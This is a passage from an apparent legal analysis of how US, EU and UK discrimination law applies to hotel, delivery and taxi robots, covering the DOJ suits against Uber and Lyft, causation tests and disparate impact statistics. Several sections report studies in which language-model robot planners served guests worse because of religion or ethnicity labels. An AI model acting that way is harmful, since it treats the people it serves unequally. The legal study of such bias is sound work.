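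Robot delivery appears to be a service "of" the restaurant, even when the robot is a mile away. If the robot's lid opens only through an app that a blind customer cannot use, the restaurant may be violating the ADA. It is less certain that the ADA covers a robot company that sells through its own app and has no premises open to the public, and the answer may depend on which court hears the case. Title II of the Civil Rights Act also guarantees the services "of" listed places, so a customer could make the same argument about racial or religious discrimination, although *Robles* did not decide that question.

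The ADA mostly does not cover manufacturers, because it "does not apply directly to the manufacture of products" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Public Comments on Other NPRM Issues*, 2010). Instead, the business that uses the equipment must make it accessible as far as it can, even if the manufacturer designed it for private homes. If a hotel rents a luggage robot that responds only to speech, a deaf guest therefore has a claim against the hotel, not the manufacturer. Waymo develops its own driving software, but the ADA covers the company because it carries passengers.

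During the same rulemaking, businesses argued that a hotel check-in kiosk need not be accessible if guests could check in at the front desk. The Department set no technical standards for such equipment, but said that existing duties would sometimes require accessible machines. It also said that an alternative to a website, such as a telephone line, has to be available during the same hours as the site. If that principle extends to robots, a hotel whose robot works all night could not rely on a human porter who leaves at ten.

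### United States v. Uber

Title III has a separate rule for private companies "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people". It applies to taxis and, according to the ADA National Network's *The ADA and Accessible Ground Transportation*, to hotel and airport shuttles. The federal government's case against Uber depends partly on whether a company that runs an app falls under this rule.

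The U.S. Department of Justice sued Uber in federal court in San Francisco on 11 September 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Uber and its drivers routinely refuse passengers who have service animals or folding wheelchairs. It also alleges that Uber charges cleaning fees for guide dogs and cancellation fees to people whom drivers have turned away, and that drivers refuse to let passengers with limited mobility sit in the front seat when they need to.

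Michael May, a blind man from Reno, told the government about a driver in Honolulu who refused his guide dog and said he did not care if Uber suspended him. In San Francisco, another driver stopped a few feet from the hotel entrance as May and his dog crossed in front of the car, then drove off and cancelled the ride. Ryan Dour, who is also blind, allows an extra 30 minutes for any Uber trip because he expects refusals.

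The government wants $125 million from Uber for passengers who complained, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Uber for Denying Rides to Passengers with Service Dogs*. Uber told CBS News that it had a "zero-tolerance policy for confirmed service denials" and fundamentally disagreed with the allegations.

Uber asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it was a technology company, not a transport company, and that its apps connect people with providers of rides, food delivery and freight. It also said that the incidents were too few, given its huge number of drivers, to show a pattern of discrimination, and that it was not responsible for what its drivers did.

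Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected all three arguments on 5 March 2026. In her *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), she wrote that every court to consider the "technology company" argument had rejected it. One had said that it "strains credulity", because Uber advertised itself as a "transportation system". Uber relied on rulings that online travel agencies and the car-sharing company Turo were not hotel operators or car rental firms, but those cases concerned different statutes, several of them tax laws.

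Judge Kim based her own conclusion on Uber's control over the service. According to the complaint, Uber decides where it operates, which vehicles qualify, what training drivers need, how they should behave and what each trip costs. If that is true, Uber is in the transport business even though it does not employ the drivers or own the cars. At this stage, the same control was also enough to make Uber answerable for its drivers' conduct.

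The complaint describes the experiences of 17 passengers. Judge Kim noted that the law sets no minimum number of incidents and found the accounts sufficient to suggest a pattern. She did not find that Uber had discriminated, because on a motion to dismiss a judge must assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a breach. The case was still pending in April, when the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) reviewed it.

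On 9 November 2026, the government filed a similar suit against Lyft in the same court, seeking $53 million for passengers, a civil penalty and an order that would make Lyft change its policies and train its drivers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Lyft for Denying Rides to Passengers with Service Dogs*, 2026). The passengers include David Tatel, a former federal appeals judge whom drivers allegedly refused twice because of his guide dog (Law360, *DOJ Says Lyft Drivers 'Insult And Demean' Disabled Riders*). Lyft denies the allegations. It says that its policies require drivers to take service animals and folding mobility aids, and that it can ban drivers who refuse (ABC News, *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities*, 2026).

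### The same rule without a driver

Judge Kim's reasoning applies even more easily to driverless cars, though neither suit involves them. Waymo chooses the service area, the vehicle and the fare, and its software drives the car, so it cannot claim that it merely introduces passengers to independent drivers.

A robotaxi company might instead argue that a service without drivers is not a taxi service, but this would probably fail. The argument would rest on federal guidance, cited in the government's complaint against Uber, that describes a taxi service as "calling for a car and a driver". The statute defines the transport it covers much more broadly, as regular service to the general public by any conveyance except aircraft, and does not mention a driver.

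Without drivers, there is also less dispute over whose conduct is at issue, because a refusal made through the dispatch software is the company's own. Responsibility is harder to assign when two companies share the service. In Austin, for example, people have booked Waymo cars through Uber's app since 2025. A court that looked at control would have to determine which company ran the part of the service where the problem occurred.

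Some of the ADA's transport rules are written as if every taxi had a driver. They require taxi companies to help passengers stow folding wheelchairs and to train staff to treat disabled people properly. A driverless taxi has no employee on board to lift a wheelchair into the boot. The company could send an attendant, or buy a vehicle that a passenger can load without help, but no court appears to have decided whether it must do either.

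The ADA also does not give wheelchair users a right to a car they can get into. Its duty to buy accessible new vehicles does not apply to cars or to vans with fewer than eight seats, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. Waymo can therefore be subject to the ADA and still lawfully buy a fleet that cannot carry Kelsey Brickl's power wheelchair, at least under that provision.

Wheelchair users have also sued to make Uber and Lyft change their policies so that more accessible vehicles are available. The Congressional Research Service found three such cases that went to trial, and the companies won all of them. In one, the court blamed the shortage of drivers with accessible vehicles. A company that buys its own cars could not blame such a shortage, though it could still claim the exemption.

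When a public transport agency hires a private company to run a service, the company must follow the rules that apply to the agency, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. These rules cover both the vehicles the company buys and how it treats passengers. A robotaxi company with such a contract could have to provide accessible vehicles that it would not have to provide in its ordinary business.

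### State laws

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all business establishments and prohibits discrimination based on sex, disability, race, religion, ancestry, citizenship and primary language. If a robot in Los Angeles ranked a guest lower because of apparent nationality, the guest would not have to argue that the ranking was based on race. The hotel robot that serves whoever answers its English question first might also raise an issue about primary language, although the Act does not require businesses to offer services in other languages.

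The Unruh Act also covers online businesses, according to *Discriminatory Denial of Service* (Brody and Bickford, 2020), a survey of all 50 states. That would help a customer of a delivery company that has an app and robots but no physical premises. The survey found that state laws clearly applied online in only five states and probably did in another 17. In some other states, courts had held that a public accommodation must be a physical place.

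Tennessee's law is also much broader than Title II. According to the State of Tennessee's *Public Accommodation*, it covers any business that serves the public, expressly including transport, and protects people from discrimination by sex and, for people aged 40 and over, by age. Younger adults can have age discrimination claims elsewhere. Pearson describes an Oregon case in which a court found age discrimination after a shop refused to sell a gun to an 18-year-old.

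In January 2020, Brody and Bickford counted six states with no meaningful general public accommodations law: Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia. Virginia passed one later that year. Pearson's 2023 count of five, which relies on a 2021 list, is consistent with that change. Lerman and Sanderson (1978) had counted twelve such states in *Discrimination in Access to Public Places*.

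The remaining gaps affect places where robots already operate. Waymo carries passengers in Texas and Georgia. If its software refused a woman a ride there because of her sex, neither Title II nor a general state law would protect her, and she would have to look for a city ordinance. In North Carolina, 24 municipalities have adopted such ordinances since December 2020, when a state ban on new ones expired.

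### Five robots and the people who are not customers

The table shows which of three federal laws apply to five kinds of robot service. "Yes" means the law covers the business, not that a claim about slow service would succeed. None of the laws prohibits sex or age discrimination.

| Robot | Title II (race, colour, religion, national origin) | Section 1981 (race) | ADA (disability) |
|---|---|---|---|
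| Hotel porter | Yes, except in some small guest houses | Yes | Yes |
| Restaurant server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shop security robot | Only if the shop contains, or is inside, a listed business | Usually only if it prevents a purchase | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | No | Yes | Yes, but with no duty to buy accessible cars |
| Pavement delivery robot | Probably, if it delivers for a restaurant where people eat | Yes, for customers | Yes for a shop's or restaurant's deliveries, uncertain for an app-only company |

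If a driverless taxi refuses a passenger for being Muslim, the passenger therefore has no claim under any of these federal laws, but would have one against a hotel that did the same.

Bystanders have the least protection. Emily Ackerman was not ordering food when the Starship robot blocked her way off the road, so she had no contract for Section 1981 to protect. The ADA's rule for businesses guarantees equal enjoyment of their services, which she was not trying to use. She might have had a better claim against the city, because a different part of the ADA covers local government. In *Barden v. Sacramento* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that this part requires cities to keep their pavements accessible, so a city that licenses delivery robots without protecting kerb ramps could face a claim under it.

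Some local laws apply to the robot company itself. California's Disabled Persons Act gives disabled people the same right as everyone else to use streets and pavements, and allows claims against companies that interfere with that right. The District of Columbia forbids outsiders from interfering, for discriminatory reasons, with someone trying to use a business. That law might help a person whom a robot keeps out of a café, but not a person who is just trying to get home.

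A bystander harmed because of race may still have a claim under Section 1981, which also guarantees everyone the equal benefit of laws "for the security of persons and property". This guarantee does not depend on a contract, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether it binds private businesses or only the state.

### The EU and the UK

EU law has no closed list of premises, so it covers shops and driverless taxis as well as hotels. But the Race Equality Directive of 2000 and a 2004 directive on sex equality in goods and services leave out many characteristics, and no EU directive generally forbids businesses to refuse customers because of religion, disability or age. The European Commission proposed one in 2008, but member states could not agree on it. Many countries' own laws go further than the directives.

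The EU regulates some manufacturers directly through the European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025. The act requires makers of certain products, including ticket machines and check-in terminals, to design them so that disabled people can use them. It does not list robots as a separate category. A lobby robot that checks guests in might count as a check-in terminal, but one that only carries bags would not.

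The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers more than either US federal law or the EU directives. It protects customers from discrimination based on race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics, including age if they are adults. It also covers the quality of a service and how a business provides it, so a British restaurant could not defend itself, as Pizza Hut did, by pointing out that the customers eventually got their food. But the Act's rule on services protects only people who seek or use a service, so a pedestrian obstructed by a delivery robot has much the same difficulty as in the US.

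British taxi law, like the American rules, is written for services with human drivers. It makes drivers personally responsible for carrying guide dogs and helping wheelchair users. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead regulates driverless services through permits. Before granting a permit, the authorities must consider whether the service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. The permit holder must publish reports on what it does to meet those passengers' needs. The Act does not require every driverless taxi to take a wheelchair.

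## Disparate treatment when a machine decides

A customer who brings a disparate treatment claim must prove that the business treated them worse because of a protected characteristic. US courts also generally require proof of intent. A human waiter who acts on a customer's race usually means to, so evidence of the cause is usually evidence of intent too. A robot's planning software can act on race without anyone intending it, so an engineer may be able to prove what caused the robot's choice even when nobody can identify a person who intended it.

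### But-for causation

The leading case on causation under Section 1981 is *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). Comcast refused to carry seven television networks owned by Byron Allen's company, citing low demand and limited bandwidth. Allen's company called these reasons pretexts and sued for billions of dollars. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because race might have played "some role" in the refusal, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. A plaintiff has to show that the loss would not have happened but for race. This means considering "what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white," as Justice Gorsuch wrote in the opinion (published by FindLaw).

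Race does not have to be the only cause. The Court pointed out later that year, in the employment case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, that events often have several but-for causes. A hotel guest may have waited partly because of their apparent origin and partly because their bags were awkwardly placed. Origin is still a but-for cause if the same guest, with the same bags but a different apparent origin, would have gone first.

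This is harder to apply to a planner that chooses partly at random. Let p₁ be the chance that a guest has to wait, given how the robot has labelled them, and p₀ the chance without that label. If the label never helps anyone, the share of waits that it caused is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a neutral robot would make each of two guests wait half the time, but guests labelled "Nigerian" wait 70% of the time. Of 100 guests with that label, 70 wait, and 50 would have waited anyway, so the label caused 20 of the 70 waits, or 29%. Civil courts normally require proof that the label more likely than not caused the wait, which means a share above 50%. Even if every guest with the label had to wait, the share would be exactly 50%, which is still too low.

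A guest could avoid this problem by arguing that each of the 100 guests lost an equal chance of going first. But the Court in *Comcast* expressly left open whether Section 1981 protects the process of making a contract or only the outcome. Justice Ginsburg argued separately that it protects both, because otherwise a lender could ask white borrowers for one reference letter and Black borrowers for five.

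The *Comcast* rule applies from the start of a lawsuit, so the guest must describe facts that make but-for causation plausible before seeing the hotel's records. A guest who only saw a robot roll past once has few such facts to describe. In the UK, if a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination, the business must then prove that the characteristic was not the reason. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, warns that a business will find this very difficult if it doesn't understand how its algorithm works.

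### Comparators, remarks and departures from policy

People rarely admit to discriminating, so US courts infer intent from circumstances. For service cases they have borrowed a test from employment law, named after *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Under Section 1981, a customer has to show that they belong to a protected group, that they tried to buy a service, that the business denied it, and that the service remained available to similar customers outside the group. The business then gives a legitimate reason, and the customer has to show that the reason is a pretext.

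Courts can be very strict about which customers count as similar. According to *The Customer Caste*, an Applebee's restaurant refused to serve a group of Black customers, saying that some of them had previously been rude or left without paying. The group lost its case partly because it could not identify white customers with the same history whom the restaurant had served. The court also did not treat the phrase "you people" as evidence of racial bias.

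Departures from policy are another common kind of evidence. At a Marriott hotel, a white employee made a Black guest show identification and accept a security escort before replacing his room key, but a white guest did not have to show identification. The court ruled for the hotel because staff had followed the policy with the Black guest. It treated the exception for the white guest as irrelevant. In another case, mall guards ejected Black men whom they had told not to walk "seven deep". The guards later left white testers alone when they walked the same way, but the court found no pretext.

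A robot's records could give a claimant better comparators than these, since they may cover thousands of guests, with the time each arrived and what each asked for. If the hotel told the planner to serve people in order of arrival, departures from that order are also easy to spot. Remarks are less useful as evidence. A language model may write out a reason for its choice, but the reason can leave out what actually changed the choice, so whether it mentions religion doesn't prove whether religion played a part.

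### Whose intention counts

A hotel company can act only through people, so a court deciding why a porter ignored a guest looks at the porter's reasons. A robot has no legal personality and no motives to examine. The court could look at the reasons of the manager who wrote the robot's instructions or the engineers who built it. But the robot's AI model may also have learned a preference for some guests over others from the writing of millions of people with no connection to the hotel.

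When a company corrects some unfair effects of its software, this can help show that it chose to leave others in place. *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of an Italian ruling on a food delivery platform, describes software that ranked riders by reliability. The company ran a simulation so that accidents at work and technical faults would not lower a rider's score, but it made no such allowance for some other reasons for absence. The court concluded that the company had deliberately designed the software to ignore those reasons. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that removed its planner's preferences about race but not those about religion would struggle to claim that it had left them in by accident.

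UK and EU law mostly avoids the problem because direct discrimination does not require intention. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, gives the example of an employer whose paper scoring system deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school. The employer is liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. Kelly-Lyth argues that the employer should also be liable when software does the scoring, whether it built, bought or licensed the software. Automated decisions may be harder to challenge in other countries. Australian law, for example, requires a "person" to discriminate, and some lawyers doubt that a fully automated decision meets that requirement.

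### A rule written by the hotel

A protected characteristic can affect a robot's choice through a rule set by the operator, a setting chosen by the developer, a preference the model learned in training, or a proxy for the characteristic. The operator's rule is the easiest to prove. If a hotel instructs its robot to serve guests from certain countries first because they tip better, the instruction is direct evidence of intent, and a guest does not need to point to others in a similar situation who were treated better.

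Showing that those guests really tip better would not help the hotel. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held the practice unlawful, since many women do not live longer than men. That was an employment case, but courts often use reasoning from employment cases in service cases. European law is similar. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's highest court stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims.

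The guest still has to prove causation. If the other guest was standing beside the robot and would have gone first under any rule, a Section 1981 claim fails despite the instruction.

### Distance by nationality

Developers sometimes use group differences to make robots more considerate. Londoño and colleagues cite a navigation system that behaves differently towards men and women, and later work questioning the social effects of such features. Similarly, a manufacturer might read that people in some countries prefer more personal space and program its robot to stop further from guests who appear to come from those countries.

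Such a setting sorts people by origin even if whoever chose it meant well. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that the rule was explicit sex discrimination and that the absence of a malevolent motive did not make it neutral.

The guest's difficulty is proving worse treatment. A robot that stops two metres away instead of one has treated the guest differently, but most courts would ask what the guest lost by it. If the guest could not reach the luggage rack, the loss is clear. Otherwise a US claim would probably fail, and a British court would have to decide whether keeping the extra distance was less favourable treatment or only different treatment.

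The manufacturer chose the setting, but US public accommodations law applies mainly to the hotel. A hotel that knows about the setting and leaves it on has adopted the rule. A hotel that never knew can reasonably argue in the US that it did not intend to discriminate, but that argument would not help it in the UK. Neither company needs the setting, because the robot could approach everyone in the same way and move back when a person does.

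### A preference the model learned in training

Suppose instead that the hotel tells the robot only to help guests with their luggage. The planner receives a description of two people, one of them labelled "Muslim", and sends the robot to the other because of that label. Nobody instructed it to do this, and US lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is disparate treatment.

One view is that the planner has classified people by religion, and that an explicit classification can be disparate treatment without malice. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), an article on credit pricing, describes disparate treatment as a decision that directly considers a forbidden characteristic, which is what this planner does. *Johnson Controls* supports this view because the Court looked at the terms of the company's policy and not at its motive. The wording of *Comcast* also supports it, because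 the test compares what happened with what would have happened to a white customer.

The opposing view is that a business can intend only what some person in it chose. Managers at Johnson Controls wrote the policy on lead, but nobody at the hotel wrote a policy on religion. In *General Building Contractors v. Pennsylvania* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Section 1981 reaches only purposeful discrimination. The Court had said in a constitutional case, *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), that purpose means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. On this view, the guest can bring only a disparate impact claim, if the statute allows one. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) recommends disparate impact law partly because victims do not have to prove what a system's creators intended.

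Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace such problems to two theories of discrimination law, one holding that it forbids sorting people by certain traits and the other that it exists to end the subordination of certain groups. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes an admissions program that reproduced existing bias because it was trained on the past decisions of racist and sexist staff. According to the review, if the patterns "seem to emerge from the data as if by magic", it is hard to establish under employment law who did anything wrong.

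No US court appears to have decided this question for a robot, and the answer may depend on what the hotel knew. The first guest to lose a place in the queue will have trouble showing that anyone intended it. But if the hotel then learns from test results that the planner puts Muslims second, and keeps using it, the hotel is knowingly running a system that sorts customers by religion. *Feeney* would be a weak defence because it concerned a preference for military veterans, which was neutral on its face. The claim is also stronger if the hotel put religion into the prompt than if the image software added it without the hotel requesting it.

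In Europe the debate is about how far direct discrimination extends. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination, which a business usually cannot justify. Many scholars had assumed that indirect discrimination was the natural category for biased software. British courts already treat a manager's unconscious bias as direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth argues that a model which learned from people's biased decisions to prefer one group has learned the same bias, so the law should treat it the same way.

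The argument fits the hotel planner well, but Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that judges have never set out a clear test for unconscious bias. Judges generally hear a witness and decide what probably influenced that person, which they cannot do with a model. The argument fits sensors less well. A detector that misses dark-skinned guests because its training images contained few of them has not copied anybody's prejudice. Kelly-Lyth thinks it would be artificial to deny that those guests lose out because of race, but accepts that existing interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover such cases.

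### Names, titles and other proxies

Even if the planner has no label for origin or religion, it may respond to a name, an accent or a headscarf. In the US, a hotel that chose such a feature in order to disadvantage a group has committed disparate treatment. The best-known example is redlining, the old practice in which businesses refused to serve whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. If the model came to use the feature without anyone choosing it, a claimant would usually have to rely on disparate impact.

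British courts instead ask whether the proxy corresponds exactly to the characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The policy did not mention sex, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man, which made it direct discrimination. Removing a characteristic from a model's inputs therefore does not rule out liability, as *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) emphasises.

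The title on a hotel booking is one such proxy, so a planner that served "Mr" before "Mrs" would be choosing by sex. Ordinary statistics can miss such a link, as Weerts and colleagues found in a US census dataset of 48,842 people. They measured how much a person's relationship to the head of the household revealed about sex, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Nearly everyone listed as "husband" was male and nearly everyone listed as "wife" was female, but the score was only 0.271 because the other categories, such as "unmarried", lowered it.

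The EU's highest court has held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, partly because courts cannot presume that all of a country's citizens share the same one. A robot that sorted guests by birthplace might therefore not directly discriminate by ethnicity under EU law, although it could do so indirectly. The same court has been more flexible about religious clothing, holding that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can be direct discrimination even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. A British court applying the exact-correspondence test might not find direct discrimination by a robot that avoided guests in headscarves, since not everyone who wears a headscarf is religious.

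Several features that look harmless can also form an exact proxy when combined. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that used to admit only boys. Now that girls attend too, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex, but attendance combined with a high enough age identifies only men. A planner with a full guest profile could combine features like this without anyone noticing, and it is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept as a proxy.

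A proxy also has to affect the result. A camera image nearly always contains enough information to estimate skin colour, but that does not show that the planner used it.

### Changing the label and running the planner again

An engineer can rerun a robot's decision with the customer's race changed, which nobody can do with a waiter's shift. The engineer takes the prompt that the planner received, changes "Black" to "white", leaves every other word alone and runs the same model again. If the robot now goes to that guest first, and would do so every time, the label was a but-for cause of the original choice. This is an almost literal way to answer Justice Gorsuch's question. It also prevents the defendant from giving the usual reply that the two customers were not really alike, which defeated the claim against Applebee's.

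Azeem and colleagues used this method to test robot planning models and described the outputs as consistent with direct discrimination. The corresponding US term is disparate treatment, not disparate impact, because the models responded to the stated trait itself and not to a neutral rule.

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023), in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*, argue that an act is discriminatory only if it passes a counterfactual test of roughly this kind. In law, passing the test is only part of the proof. It does not show that anyone intended the result. It also does not show that the guest lost something the statute protects, which is a separate step under *Comcast*. The experiment also has to reproduce the original event. If the hotel did not keep the prompt, or the supplier has since updated the model, the result may not show how the machine would have treated the guest at the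 time.

Changing a label is also different from changing a person's race. GPT-3.5 treated "Black" and "African-American" guests differently in the luggage test, so the result can depend on which word the robot's software uses. Some philosophers even argue that race and sex are too bound up with the rest of a person's life for anyone to vary them separately. Supporters of the method reply that testers must at least state exactly what they changed. The objection matters most when the experiment finds no difference, because a planner that doesn't respond to the word "Nigerian" may still respond to the guest's name, which stayed in the prompt.

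In British law, a but-for link to a protected characteristic can also exist without discrimination. One tribunal dismissed the sex discrimination claim of a woman whose manager sacked her after their relationship ended. She would not have been in the relationship but for her sex, yet the tribunal found that the manager sacked her because of the break-up. Likewise, if a robot breaks down on a hotel's women-only floor, the guests there wait because of the breakdown, and their sex explains only why they are on that floor. British courts ask whether a protected characteristic significantly influenced the decision, even if it was not the main cause.

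### Serving women first and helping disabled guests

A hotel might program its robot to help women first as a courtesy. Neither Title II nor Section 1981 covers sex discrimination, so a man who had to wait would have to sue under state law. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), California's Supreme Court held that "Ladies' Day" discounts at car washes and bars violated the state's Unruh Act. Courts in some other states have allowed such discounts.

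In *Peake v Automotive Products* (1977), the Court of Appeal rejected, partly on grounds of chivalry, a complaint about a factory that let women leave five minutes before men. Two years later it abandoned that ground and kept only the argument that five minutes was too trivial to matter. A hotel might make the same argument about a six-minute wait for luggage. But in *Gill v El Vino* (1982), the court ruled against a London wine bar that refused to serve women at the bar, although they could get the same drinks at a table. A robot that always makes men wait, in front of other guests, seems closer to the *El Vino* case.

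Favouring a minority to correct past unfairness is also risky. Section 1981 protects white customers too, as the Supreme Court held in *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976). A white guest could therefore object to a planner like Mistral 7B, which tended to help guests of other ethnicities first, but would find it as hard as anyone else to prove intent.

Disability law is different because it lets businesses treat disabled people more favourably. People cannot bring a claim under the ADA that a business discriminated against them for not being disabled, and the UK's Equality Act has a similar rule. A robot may take a wheelchair user's bags first without giving the other guest a disability claim, and the law sometimes requires such help. But the ADA does not oblige disabled people to accept it. A robot that takes a blind guest's suitcase without asking, but waits for everyone else's permission,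 treats that guest worse because of disability, even if its designers meant it to help.

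## Disparate impact and the duty to modify a service

A hotel robot that goes to whichever guest answers first can disadvantage a guest who stammers, even if it has no information about disability. If nobody at the hotel intended this, a disparate treatment claim would probably fail in the US. The guest could instead challenge the rule because of its effects, or ask the hotel to change how the robot works. Asking for a change usually has the firmer legal basis, because the ADA expressly requires reasonable modifications. Federal law on the effects of neutral rules is unsettled and has been narrowing since 2025.

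### The three-step test

A disparate impact claim in the US has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and proves that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The business justifies the practice.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would serve the business's purpose.

In *Dominic Hardie v. NCAA* (2017), the Ninth Circuit applied these steps to a public accommodation. Hardie, a Black basketball coach, had a 2001 conviction for possessing cocaine. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which regulates US college sport, barred anyone with a felony conviction from coaching at the youth tournaments it certified. An economist working for Hardie surveyed 541 applicants. Among those the NCAA had rejected over a felony, 80.1% were Black, compared with 46.5% of those it had approved. The NCAA did not dispute that this was a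 significant disparity, and Hardie mostly accepted its aims of protecting children and keeping recruitment honest.

Hardie lost because he had too little evidence for the alternatives he proposed. He had not shown that an earlier NCAA policy, which admitted people whose non-violent convictions were at least seven years old, would work equally well. He also proposed assessing each applicant individually, but none of his experts had estimated how that would change the racial disparity.

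### Measuring the disparity

Suppose that within two minutes the hotel robot helps 360 of 400 guests without a speech disability (90%) and 78 of 100 guests with a speech disability (78%). Dividing 78 by 90 gives a ratio of 0.87.

US employment lawyers often compare such a ratio with the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of a disparate impact. The robot's ratio is above 80%, and would fall below it only if the robot helped fewer than 72 of the 100 guests with a speech disability in time.

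A significance test asks whether chance could explain the gap. Across all 500 guests, the robot helped 87.6% in time, so

z = (0.90 − 0.78) / √(0.876 × 0.124 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 3.3

The gap is 3.3 standard deviations, or 3.3 times the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large. If the robot served both groups equally well, a gap of at least this size would appear in about one in 900 such samples. US courts have often treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as too large to be due to chance.

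The two measures give different results because the ratio measures the size of the disparity and z measures the strength of the evidence for it. With the same percentages but only 50 guests, z would be about 1, which is too weak to establish a disparity. With 50,000 guests, a gap between 90% and 89% would give a z of about 3, although few guests would notice the difference. A confidence interval is more informative than either number alone. Here it runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points, so the disparity is probably real but could be small or large.

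The four-fifths rule also works poorly for services. Employers turn down many applicants, but most customers get served, so the ratio of success rates stays close to 1. A robot that failed 1% of one group and 20% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.81, despite failing the second group 20 times as often. In the hotel, guests with a speech disability are 2.2 times as likely as other guests to wait more than two minutes, which describes their experience better than the success ratio of 0.87.

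Either calculation requires knowing who has a speech disability, which the robot's logs would not normally record. Hardie's economist had a similar problem because the NCAA did not collect data on race. Besides using the survey, he or she predicted the race of 1,105 applicants from their addresses and census data. That method would not work for stammering, so a claimant would probably have to survey guests or run a test.

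### Whether the rule caused the disparity

Even a significant gap does not show that the robot's rule caused it. Suppose most of the guests with a speech disability had come for the same conference and checked in on a busy evening, when everyone waited longer. The totals could then break down like this:

| Helped within two minutes | No speech disability | Speech disability |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 304 of 320 (95%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
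| Busy hours | 56 of 80 (70%) | 48 of 68 (71%) |
| All guests | 360 of 400 (90%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

At any given hour, the robot treated the two groups almost identically, so the disparity would come from the conference and a claim against the rule would fail. If the 12-point gap remained among guests who arrived at the same hour, the claimant would have much better evidence.

If a robot's logs record when it asked its question, when each guest began to answer and when the software accepted the answer, an engineer can calculate how much of the delay came from speech recognition. A claimant who can say only that "the robot is slow" has probably not identified a particular practice.

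### The hotel's justification and the alternatives

The hotel would argue that sending the robot to the first guest who answers keeps it busy and shortens the average wait. The strength of that defence depends on the legal standard. Under the test in *Hardie*, a practice must serve a legitimate goal "in a significant way" but need not be essential. The hotel must produce evidence for its justification, but the claimant has the ultimate burden of proof. The hotel might well succeed under this test.

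The hotel would have more difficulty defending its rule in New Jersey. Under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), the business itself must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. "Substantial" means a core interest directly related to what the business does. Carrying luggage promptly probably qualifies, but the hotel would still have to explain why it needs this particular rule when listening for three more seconds would add less than 1% to a six-minute trip.

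The claimant could propose that longer pause, a button on the robot, or service in order of arrival. After *Hardie*, a plausible suggestion isn't enough, and the claimant should estimate its effect. This is easier with software than with a policy on criminal records, because an engineer can apply a proposed rule to the recorded requests and calculate who would have gone first. The button would need a live trial, because there are no recordings of guests using one.

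The Ninth Circuit explained that the alternative must also narrow the gap between the groups, not just help more people in the disadvantaged group. Suppose a faster robot helped 98% of guests without a speech disability in time and 82% of guests with one. Both groups would be better off, but the gap would grow from 12 points to 16, so the faster robot would not count as a less discriminatory alternative.

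### Where effects claims are available in late 2026

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Title II of the Civil Rights Act allows disparate impact claims, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left the question open in *Hardie*. Other courts have reached different answers. A federal appeals court allowed such a claim against a swimming club in 1974, and a Florida trial court allowed one in *Robinson v. Power Pizza* (1998) against a pizza business that would not deliver to a mostly Black community. Another Florida trial court rejected the theory a year later in a case against the restaurant chain Denny's. If a robot delivery company left out a Black neighbourhood, whether a disparate impact claim under Title II could proceed could therefore depend on the court.

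Judge Faber, who agreed with the result in *Hardie*, wanted the court to reject disparate impact claims under Title II outright. Faber argued that discriminating "on the ground of" race means acting because of race, and that Title II does not mention effects. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represented Hardie, relied on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Inclusive Communities* that civil rights laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. Title II's guarantee of "full and equal enjoyment" arguably describes a consequence for the customer, but it is less explicit than the housing law in that case, which forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable".

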